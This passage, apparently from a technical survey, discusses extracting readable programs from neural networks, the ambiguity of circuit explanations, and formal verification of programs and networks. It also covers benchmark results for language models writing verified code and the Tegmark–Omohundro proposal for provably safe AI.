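Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" makes the task harder to solve directly, but it creates another shortcut. The highest-scoring explanations then revealed which profession each label stood for and did not explain how the classifier worked.

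Tests of readable programs have the same weakness. A language model that already knows how to sort can predict the output of a correct sorting program without reading it. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model being explained is wrong. For a program, these are inputs on which it fails, where general knowledge of the task helps less.

### Do the names mean what they say?

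John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that names make some models look more understandable than they are. He considers a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The names make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics never uses them. The same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's productivity. With random strings as names, the model would make the same predictions, but a reader couldn't tell what it was about.

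Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Checking that a variable called "tree" tracks trees is then the same problem as checking that a neuron does. He suggests we may even be lucky that the parts of a neural network have no names, because it is at least obvious that we don't know what they mean.

NEAR, a direct search method, produced a short "sniffing" program that mostly tested where in the cage the mice were, so anyone who trusted its name would have misunderstood it. Misleading names are less of a problem for exact tasks. In a program for binary addition, a reader can check the name "carry" against the definition of a carry in every case.

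According to one reply to Wentworth, his title is too strong because it doesn't account for size. A probabilistic program with 5 unnamed parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000 for the same task. But if the program needs a trillion and the deep learning model a quadrillion, nobody can read either of them.

A program synthesis researcher offered decision trees that imitate other models as a counterexample, and argued that being able to trace a decision through a tree is already a victory. Another commenter answered that people could trace any single decision of a tree that imitated GPT-3, but would still struggle to predict its behavior in a new situation. Slack and colleagues found a similar gap, on a much smaller scale, between running a network and predicting the effect of a change.

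Other commenters pointed out that people often choose the names and build the connection to the world themselves. A "season" variable may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve. Wentworth replied that variables in handwritten software also drift from what they supposedly represent, which causes many ordinary bugs. He agreed that the problem is much worse when a computer generates the system. One commenter noted that some understanding doesn't require names, since an analyst can recognise a Fourier transform without knowing what its inputs stand for.

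### Readability at the scale of general intelligence

Some participants expected neither kind of model to be readable at the scale of general intelligence, where a system can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people do. One participant accepted that a small program for recognising handwritten characters could be readable, but doubted that a model of the whole world would be, as it might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would need names for the intuitions a physicist uses when thinking about mathematics, for example, and the participant saw no automatic way to provide them.

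A researcher in probabilistic programming replied that large readable models already exist, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's image-rendering software. No one person may understand all of either, but people can learn how they work and extend them. The commenter agreed that readable models can be useful, but said the question was whether one could be enough for general intelligence. These examples also come from human engineers, who divide a system into parts they can maintain. A program found by automatic search need not have such parts.

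Designers could push the learning process towards readable results, but a forum comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that it is hard to know how strongly to push. According to the commenter, a light push towards sparse networks or symbolic programs leaves the result nearly as messy as before and a strong one severely impairs the system, though some setting in between might work. A strong push can also require much more computation, as Gao and colleagues' sparse models show.

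### Many explanations for one network

Even correct names don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability identify a single algorithm. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations, including one that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

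The researchers first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each neuron in these circuits, and often found more than one. For example, suppose a neuron outputs A + B, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the table. The neuron computes *or* if any value above 0.5 counts as a 1, but *and* if only values above 1.5 do. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

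The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with algorithms. They found 56 different formulas for exclusive-or with up to three levels of *and*, *or* and *not*, and tested two of them on the network:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

To test a formula, Méloux and colleagues assigned a group of neurons to each intermediate step and copied those neurons' activity from one input to another. For example, the step "not (A and B)" is 0 for the input (1, 1), which makes the output 0, but the step is 1 for (0, 0). According to the formula, copying the activity of this step's neurons from (0, 0) to (1, 1) should therefore change the output to 1. An assignment is perfect if the network's output agrees with the formula after every such swap. They found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each formula.

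The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

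These totals are higher than the number of different algorithms that fit, because the same formula in a different group of neurons counts as another explanation. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so the tests put few constraints on an explanation. A task with thousands of inputs might rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but say anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

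They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will solve the problem. In their experiments, this still left more than one explanation, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to cover the whole network, with a reason for anything left out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each is good enough to predict or control the network.

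### Choosing among equally good programs

Direct search can also produce many programs that do a task about equally well. These make up the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of program f, and L* is the lowest error that any program in the language achieves, the set contains every program with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

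where ε is a small tolerance. For example, if the best decision tree misclassifies 100 people out of 1,000 and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every tree that misclassifies at most 110.

The 56 formulas for exclusive-or form a Rashomon set with no errors. Someone who wants to replace the network can use any of them, so they might as well choose the one they find clearest. But someone who wants to know how the network computes exclusive-or can't choose a formula just because it is easy to read. Tests that support two incompatible formulas don't show which one describes the network.

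When a program replaces the network, the choice of program can still matter. Programs that agree on the examples can differ on other inputs. For instance, (x − y)² and x + y − 2xy are equal when x and y are each 0 or 1, but not when x is 2 and y is 0. Two decision trees that each misclassify 100 people may misclassify different people. Before choosing the clearest program, the user has to decide which of these differences matter, and may not be able to tell from the examples alone.

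Having several acceptable programs is also a problem if the user wants to learn about the world. Suppose one decision tree predicts an illness from age and another predicts it equally well from blood pressure. A clinic could use either for prediction, but choosing the clearer tree wouldn't show which factor causes the illness. This problem arises whether the programs come from search or extraction.

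Having several explanations of a network can also be acceptable if the user only wants to control it. Suppose an engineer wants to change the exclusive-or network so that it computes *or*. With a perfect assignment for the first formula, the engineer can hold the neurons for "not (A and B)" at the activity they have on input (0, 0), and the output becomes A or B. This works even though the second formula also fits the network. Using either formula to predict the network's behavior on untested inputs is riskier, because explanations that pass the same tests can still disagree on those inputs.

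## What can be proved about the result?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but it establishes only the exact statement it proves. For a program that comes from search or extraction, three separate claims matter:

- Correctness: the program meets its specification.
- Equivalence: the program gives the same outputs as the network it came from.
- Adequacy: the specification captures what people actually want.

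A computer can check proofs of correctness and equivalence. Adequacy compares a formal statement with an intention that nobody has stated formally, so people have to judge it. Which claims matter depends on what the program is for:

| Purpose | Correctness | Equivalence | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program found by search | needed | no network to match | needed |
| Run an extracted program instead of the network | needed | not needed | needed |
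| Use a program to explain a network | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Prove that a network is safe by way of its program | needed | needed | needed |

The last row combines a proof about the program with a proof about how closely the network matches it. If a driving program never exceeds a speed limit and the network always gives the same output as the program, the network never exceeds the limit either. If their outputs can differ by up to δ, the same guarantee requires the program to stay at least δ below the limit.

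### Proving a program correct

The exclusive-or task illustrates a general proof. A program for it can keep the previous bit in a variable p, which starts at 0. For each new bit x, it outputs the exclusive-or of x and p, then sets p to x. Under the specification, output i must be the exclusive-or of bits i and i − 1, counting bit 0 as 0.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. The invariant here is that p equals bit i − 1 just before the program reads bit i. This is true at the start. If it is true before bit i, the output is correct and p becomes bit i, so it is also true before bit i + 1. By induction, the program is correct on streams of every length.

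*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof, and compares three systems for writing such programs. In Dafny and Verus, which works with the language Rust, the programmer adds hints, such as invariants, that have no effect when the program runs. A constraint solver then tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a proof assistant, the user builds the proof from commands called tactics, and a checker confirms each step.

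Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker for Metamath, another proof system, takes only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore accept a proof from a language model they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker. This matters because writing proofs by hand is slow. Tegmark and Omohundro say that building and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took enormous effort.

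### How often language models succeed

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models had to write code and a proof that it met a formal specification. 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one model. Verus proofs also have to handle machine details such as integer overflow. The Lean score is probably low because the models learned Lean from mathematical theorems rather than code.

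Success rates in Lean have since risen sharply. On Verina, a set of 189 small tasks, nine models together solved 25.4% in the 2025 evaluation, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 68.8% with access to Lean's tools, and 74.6% when it also planned the program and the proof together. With the same planning, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 59.3% to 72.0%. The two years' set-ups differ, so better models may not account for the whole gain.

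Models do better when they don't have to write the program. DafnyBench supplies finished programs with some of the proof hints removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model score on it rose from about 68% to about 89%. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents were given the code and specifications for about 1,000 Rust problems. They proved every theorem, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The researchers verify code for customers, so they have a commercial interest in this result.

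Memorizing published proofs can't fully explain such scores. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tested an agent on 72 lemmas (intermediate theorems) that had never had a Lean proof. The agent proved all of them in under two hours, and 90.3% of them on the first attempt.

Large programs are still difficult to prove correct. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write and prove whole software repositories in Lean. The best set-up passed over 80% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Agents often failed to find invariants shared by several parts of a repository, or to keep the whole repository consistent. An extracted algorithm is usually a single short function, the kind of program current models handle best.

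### A correct proof of the wrong statement

If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that type checking catches malformed statements but not this kind of omission, because a well-formed statement can still express the wrong relation.

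Running time is easy to leave out of a specification. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty and for only 28.0% of hard ones. After translation to Python, only 6 of the 52 medium-difficulty programs passed the contest's tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The translation may have slowed them down, but the proofs didn't cover running time.

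Experts also write faulty specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Their agents got from specification to verified code on up to 96.2% of the entries with sound premises. Faults in a benchmark can therefore make language models look much worse at proof than they are. Some English descriptions also had more than one defensible reading, so a model could write a reasonable specification that didn't match the reference.

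If a language model writes a specification by reading the program, it may copy the program's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty code. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a valid specification that was consistent with the original requirement. When a specification wrongly let faulty code pass, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 and 12 in one setting, and 21 and 13 in another.

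Extraction carries the same risk, because a specification written from a program that faithfully reproduces the network would count the network's mistakes as correct behaviour. The specification therefore needs a source other than the network.

Examples can help people catch bad specifications. VeriContest runs each specification on correct input-output pairs, which it should accept, and on altered ones, which it should reject. The empty list would expose the faulty sorting specification this way. These tests can still miss errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that standard verification tools establish that code meets a specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures the intended meaning.

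### Why networks are harder to verify

A network verifier receives a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and has to decide whether every input x that satisfies P gives an output that satisfies Q:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of conditions for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice. One condition is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

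Many networks use ReLU units, which are off (output zero) when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula can violate a linear condition. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns to check.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-complete. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that this holds even for simple networks. The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. If x and y are bits, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, 1 − ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when at least one of them is 0. Adding these gives

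2 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1),

which reaches 2 only if both conditions hold, meaning that x and y differ.

The same construction works for any list of conditions that each require at least one of several bits to have a given value. A verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches the number of conditions can also tell whether all the conditions can be met at once. With three bits per condition, this is a classic NP-complete problem. Allowing fractional inputs doesn't make it easier, because requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero forces any x from 0 to 1 to be exactly 0 or 1.

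Verification is also no harder than other NP-complete problems, because someone who knows which units are on can quickly confirm a violation if one exists. Like the earlier results about program search, this result concerns the worst case.

How hard it is to prove something about a network depends on more than its size. The exclusive-or network has a layer of 229 units. If these are ReLUs, there are 2²²⁹ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. But the layer's only input is one number, and each unit switches at most once as that number increases, so at most 230 patterns can occur.

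A proof that this network matches the four-state machine from earlier would be short. We would assign each state an interval of hidden values, then use eight checks to confirm that a 0 and a 1 each send every interval into the interval for the correct next state. Four more checks would confirm that the output is right throughout each interval. If all twelve succeed and the starting value is in the start state's interval, the network and the machine agree on streams of every length.

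### How far verifiers reach

Verifiers have no single limit on the size of network they can handle. Researchers compare them each year on standard problems, mostly small controllers and image classifiers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) says that current techniques remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

Kohler and colleagues measured how verification time changes with the size of a policy. They used small ReLU networks, with layouts up to 16 × 16, that they had distilled from larger ones, and generated 500 random questions for each task. A useful question for a lunar lander would be whether the policy can ever push downwards when it is close to the ground. They reported times only for questions where the verifier proved that the answer was no. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with a policy's running time and with its length in bytes.

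Those measurements don't show how much faster decision trees would be to verify. Kohler and colleagues left trees out because verifying them requires different software. Random questions may also be easier or harder than those an engineer would ask.

A proof about a network may not hold when the network runs, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while computers round after each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work that found inputs for which rounding made a certified network violate its guarantee, and other work that hid a backdoor in the rounding errors. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which may vary between machines. A program that uses only whole numbers or bits avoids most of these problems, which is a practical advantage of extracting exact code.

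### Shorter proofs through understanding

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For each transformer, they wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

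The transformers work in two steps. An attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof, which use this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
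| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without a trick for combining terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. For example, the network must output 50 for the list 7, 50, 12, 30 if it outputs 50 whenever the 7 and the 12 are replaced by any mixture of 50s, 30s and copies of a single smaller number from the list. The proof therefore only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers.

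The shortest proofs take more shortcuts. They treat many small numbers together and bound some parts of the calculation separately instead of checking every combination. Each shortcut means the proof must use the worst case for whatever it skips, so the proved accuracy falls to 70.2% although the network's real accuracy hasn't changed.

A small example shows how such losses arise and how the trick in the last row can avoid them. Suppose a score is f + g, where both parts depend on y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is 10. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is 0. The sum is always 10, but adding the separate worst cases of f and g gives 0. Moving the average of g for each y into f before taking the worst cases recovers the 10.

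More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention weights with a single pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. Their bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, since a simple and accurate one should produce a short proof with a tight bound. This is a stricter test than matching a sample of activations, because the proof has to cover every input.

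The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks is noise that nobody can explain. A hundred errors of at most 0.01 can add up to 1 in the worst case, although random errors would typically partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

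Although the transformers trained to find the largest number in a list had only one layer and no MLPs, the best short proof of their accuracy leaves nearly 5% of the inputs uncovered. A program that scans the list and remembers the largest number so far has a short proof of perfect accuracy for lists of any length.

### Circuits that come with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove a form of equivalence between a network and one of its circuits. The usual way to find a circuit is to remove parts of the network one at a time, keeping each removal if the outputs stay close enough to the original network's on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the outputs stay close throughout a region around the samples. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier searches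 the region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

The comparison of the two methods used image classifiers, with 100 circuits per dataset. The table shows how many of the sampled circuits stayed close to the network throughout the region. All the certified circuits stay close by construction.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified |
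|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Most sampled circuits failed under small changes to the input. Fixing this took only a few more parts but thousands of times as much computation.

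The method also addresses a weakness in the tests of sparse transformers described earlier, which froze everything outside a circuit at its average value. Hadad and colleagues' method can instead require the circuit to work for every value the rest of the network could produce over a region of inputs. When they applied this standard to circuits found with average values, 33.3% to 63.3% passed, depending on the dataset.

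Shrinking a circuit by removing parts one at a time can stop too early. Suppose three parts compute y, x and x, and the network takes the exclusive-or of all three. The two copies of x cancel, so the result is y. Removing either copy alone changes the result, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues also give conditions under which one-at-a-time removal provably can't get stuck like this.

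A certified circuit is guaranteed to behave like the network only in regions around chosen inputs. A person can study the circuit to learn about the network there, but they still have to work out what its parts compute before they have an algorithm.

### Networks written to be checked

Proving things about a network can be easy if someone designs its weights with proof in mind. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a plain-language specification and write a Python program that sets every weight of a small network, without using training data. The method resembles the way Mehta and colleagues wrote transformers by hand, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues set out to prove the results instead of only testing them.

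Twelve of the 15 networks were certified as exact on stated sets of inputs, each in about a minute or less. One of them, the day-of-week network, had to be corrected first because it contained a 4 instead of a 5, so its answer for every date was off by one day. Of the other three, one calculates income tax with an error proved to be at most $1.90, and two handle noisy signals for which no exact answer exists.

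These proofs apply to the rounded arithmetic that the networks use. The usual format, float32, stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, but not 2²⁴ + 1. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The float32 theorem in *Spec2Weights* rules out such problems when all the terms a unit adds are multiples of the same small step, such as 1/16, and their absolute values total at most 2²⁴ steps. No partial sum then needs rounding, whatever the order of addition.

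If every unit meets this condition, running the network on all possible inputs proves that it is exact. The condition fails on hardware settings that use lower precision, so the certificate has to list those settings.

Many of the networks have too many possible inputs to test each one. The network for the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers, has 10¹⁶. Its calculation passes through only 145 distinct states, so checking those took 0.11 seconds. Small whole-number weights keep the number of states low. Trained networks rarely have such weights, so these proofs don't carry over to networks in general.

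The shortest-path network shows how a proof can find a limit that tests miss. The network stores a "closeness" for each point on a map, starting at 4,096 for the source and 0 everywhere else. In each round, it subtracts the length of each connecting road from the closeness of the neighbour at the other end, and raises a point's closeness to the largest result if that is higher than its current value. The point's distance from the source is then 4,096 minus its closeness. Checking about 17 million pairs of numbers proved that the network always takes the larger one, and induction extends the result to maps of any size.

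Closeness can't fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. With roads of length 5, the first wrong answer should come at the 820th road, at a distance of 4,100, and it did. The network had passed every test on maps with up to 200 points. Since roads are at most 5 long, no distance on such a map can exceed 199 × 5 = 995, so those tests could not have exposed the limit.

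Random testing also missed smaller faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights, and 567 of these changes made a network inexact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs failed to detect 42 of the 567, while the certificates decided every case.

They then generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first submissions as exact, covering check digits, network routing and calendars. The other five, all tax schedules, were not exact but were within $0.11 at every whole dollar up to $2 million. Under scoring rules by which Claude passed on all 30, a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed on 25 in its better run.

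These networks are useful when a device can run only networks, or when a larger model has to combine learned and exact parts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that the program itself is simpler for a stand-alone rule. Someone who already has the specification and wants the answer has little reason to use a network.

### What training can't learn

*Spec2Weights* also contains two theorems about learning from examples, which matter for extraction because nobody can extract an algorithm that training never found.

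One theorem covers inputs that are zero in every training example. Gradient descent updates a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the data never changes the weights on these inputs, and more data of the same kind won't help. A second part of the theorem proves that no learning method, including direct search, can use the examples to distinguish two rules that differ only outside the training inputs.

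For example, networks trained to find the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 got 6.7% to 15.4% right in other centuries, where guessing would get 14.3%. Giving them the century as a single number, so that no input was always zero during training, made the results worse.

The other theorem concerns checksums like Luhn's. If the digits are random, knowing all but one of them reveals nothing about whether the number is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a large family of such checksums, the gradient hardly depends on which checksum produced the labels, so it gives almost no information about which rule to learn. This dependence shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer.

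Trained networks stayed at chance on Luhn, scoring between 49.3% and 51.0% after more than 10 million examples. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the theorem is about a family of checksums and the experiment used only one. The comparison with the language model is also uneven, because the language model read the rule and the trained networks saw only examples. It's also easy to mistake a failure to train for proof that a task can't be learned. Bhattacharjee and colleagues once claimed that gradient descent couldn't learn to check Sudoku grids, but withdrew the claim when better training settings reached 100%.

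### Extract, prove and deploy

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to be allowed to run only with a proof that their code meets a specification. AI would discover an algorithm, and either a language model would write it as code or an automated tool would extract it from a network. Powerful hardware would not run anything without such a proof. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

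They argue that only proof is enough against a highly capable adversary. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and the adversary may find out how. The argument is sound for a formally stated property. But the proof could be as long as a check of every state, and even for one of Gross and colleagues' small transformers, running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

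The stronger objection is that many real requirements have no formal specification. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network's specification should cover the inputs it will receive in use, but in most cases nobody can define those inputs precisely. Researchers often settle for robustness, which requires that small changes to a known input change the output only slightly. Robustness doesn't ensure that the output is correct, since a vision system that never recognises a pedestrian also meets this requirement.

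Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of this problem. They set aside how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier goals, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials, which they call quite easy to formalise. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so even this requirement doesn't exclude everyone people want to keep out.

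The proof step of the proposal looks much more realistic than it did in 2023, because language models now write verified code for many small tasks. Extraction from large networks still doesn't work. It would be most valuable for tasks such as translation and image recognition, where networks outperform any code people know how to write, but nobody has a full specification for these tasks. Where a full specification exists, a language model can often write the verified program directly, without extracting it from a trained network.

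It is still useful to prove that a system meets a partial specification. For example, a collision-avoidance system must never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This rule doesn't define good flying, but a system that breaks it is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring a proof that each action recommended by an unreadable system is safe. This avoids extracting the system's algorithm, but someone still has to state formally which actions are safe.

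## Does every capable network contain a program short enough to read?

Some capable networks probably don't contain a program short enough to read, although nobody can say for certain whether any particular large network does. Extraction and direct search both assume that the task has such a program. Using an extracted program to explain a network also assumes that the network itself uses a short program, which may be false even when the task has one. Addition has a short program, for example, but language models may not use it.

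### Most functions have no short program

A function that gives a yes or no for every 20-bit string can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits. Even if each program computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in 2^48,575, so almost none of these functions has a program even 5% shorter than its table.

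The tasks people care about have regularities, so a network trained on one is much shorter than a list of every input and output. But the network can still be far too long to read. Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A program 100 times shorter would still have around 3 million lines of 50 characters each.

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a function, so failing to find a short one never proves that none exists. The evidence on whether large networks contain short programs is therefore indirect.

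### Would a program perform as well?

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect performance to suffer if verified software replaces a network. Code that copied a network's arithmetic would give the same answers, but they describe the inner workings of language models as far too messy to verify easily. Their claim therefore depends on there being a shorter, cleaner program that is just as accurate. They argue that such programs are possible but don't test this.

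They point out that human brains are also unreadable, yet scientists have written down how objects move under gravity. This shows that some tasks brains perform have short programs. However, the formula for gravity doesn't describe how a brain judges where a ball will land, and no one has written down a formula for recognising faces, which people also do.

The results so far give some reason for doubt. The readable driving programs described earlier were slower than the network they imitated, and a language model solved more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by answering directly than by writing programs. A better program may exist in each case.

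Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a benchmark for extraction. Its designers would use verified code for an algorithm such as Quicksort to produce training data and train a network on that data. Researchers would then try to recover the algorithm from the network. This would be a good test of extraction methods, but every task would have a short program by design, so success would be little evidence about tasks such as translation, for which nobody knows a short program.

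### The case that training finds programs

Interpretability researchers often make a more hopeful argument, that deep learning is a form of program synthesis. Here, a program is anything built by combining simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, and its values can be continuous. The number of inputs is limited because a single piece that took every input could be a lookup table.

The theoretical ideal behind this argument is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent reaches similarly simple programs by a different method.

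The most direct evidence comes from networks that people have reverse-engineered. One is the small transformer that learned to do modular addition with waves. Another is InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Olah and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between its neurons and found that its car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. The network also uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

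There is also an argument from size. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε takes a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as

ε^(−d/r),

where r measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, this is about 10⁵⁰, ignoring constant factors. But suppose the function is a tree of 99 smaller functions with two inputs each. By the same formula, each of these needs only about 10 parameters, so the whole tree needs about 1,000, plus some extra to stop errors from building up. Real networks handle images with a million inputs using far fewer than 10⁵⁰ parameters, so their tasks must have some special structure. Being built from small parts is a natural candidate.

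A third kind of evidence is how networks perform on new inputs. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained the same image network once on correct labels and once on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly but did well on new images only after training on the correct labels. We would expect this if networks learn a simple program when one fits the data and memorise only when none does.

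There are other possible explanations, though, such as a preference for smooth functions, which could also help a network do well on new images. The argument also leaves open how to tell one program from another. If someone gradually changes a network's weights until it runs a different algorithm, its behaviour changes gradually too, and there is no obvious point at which the program switches.

The usual objection to this hypothesis is that most networks look disorganized inside. Supporters answer with an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor running video games. The methods failed to reveal how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. So a failure to find a program in a network doesn't show that there isn't one. But this reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any failed extraction can be blamed on the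 methods.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the programs may be too long to read, because a program made entirely of simple pieces can still have a billion of them. People can understand InceptionV1's car detector by looking at a few parts at a time, but that doesn't give them a short program for all 1,000 categories.

### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test because it is known to have a short program. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

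The researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another to see which parts of the model affected the answer. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all activity outside this circuit of heads and neurons with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the middle and later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, had to stay active.

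Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the score of every answer that ends in 8. Of the 31 numbers in the range, only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and other neurons can separate those three. If the correct answer is 158, the neurons together give it the highest score, even though no single neuron computes it.

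Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose. The prompts that most activated a neuron had to overlap by more than 60% with the prompts that the rule describes.

They then tested whether the model depends on the rules. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

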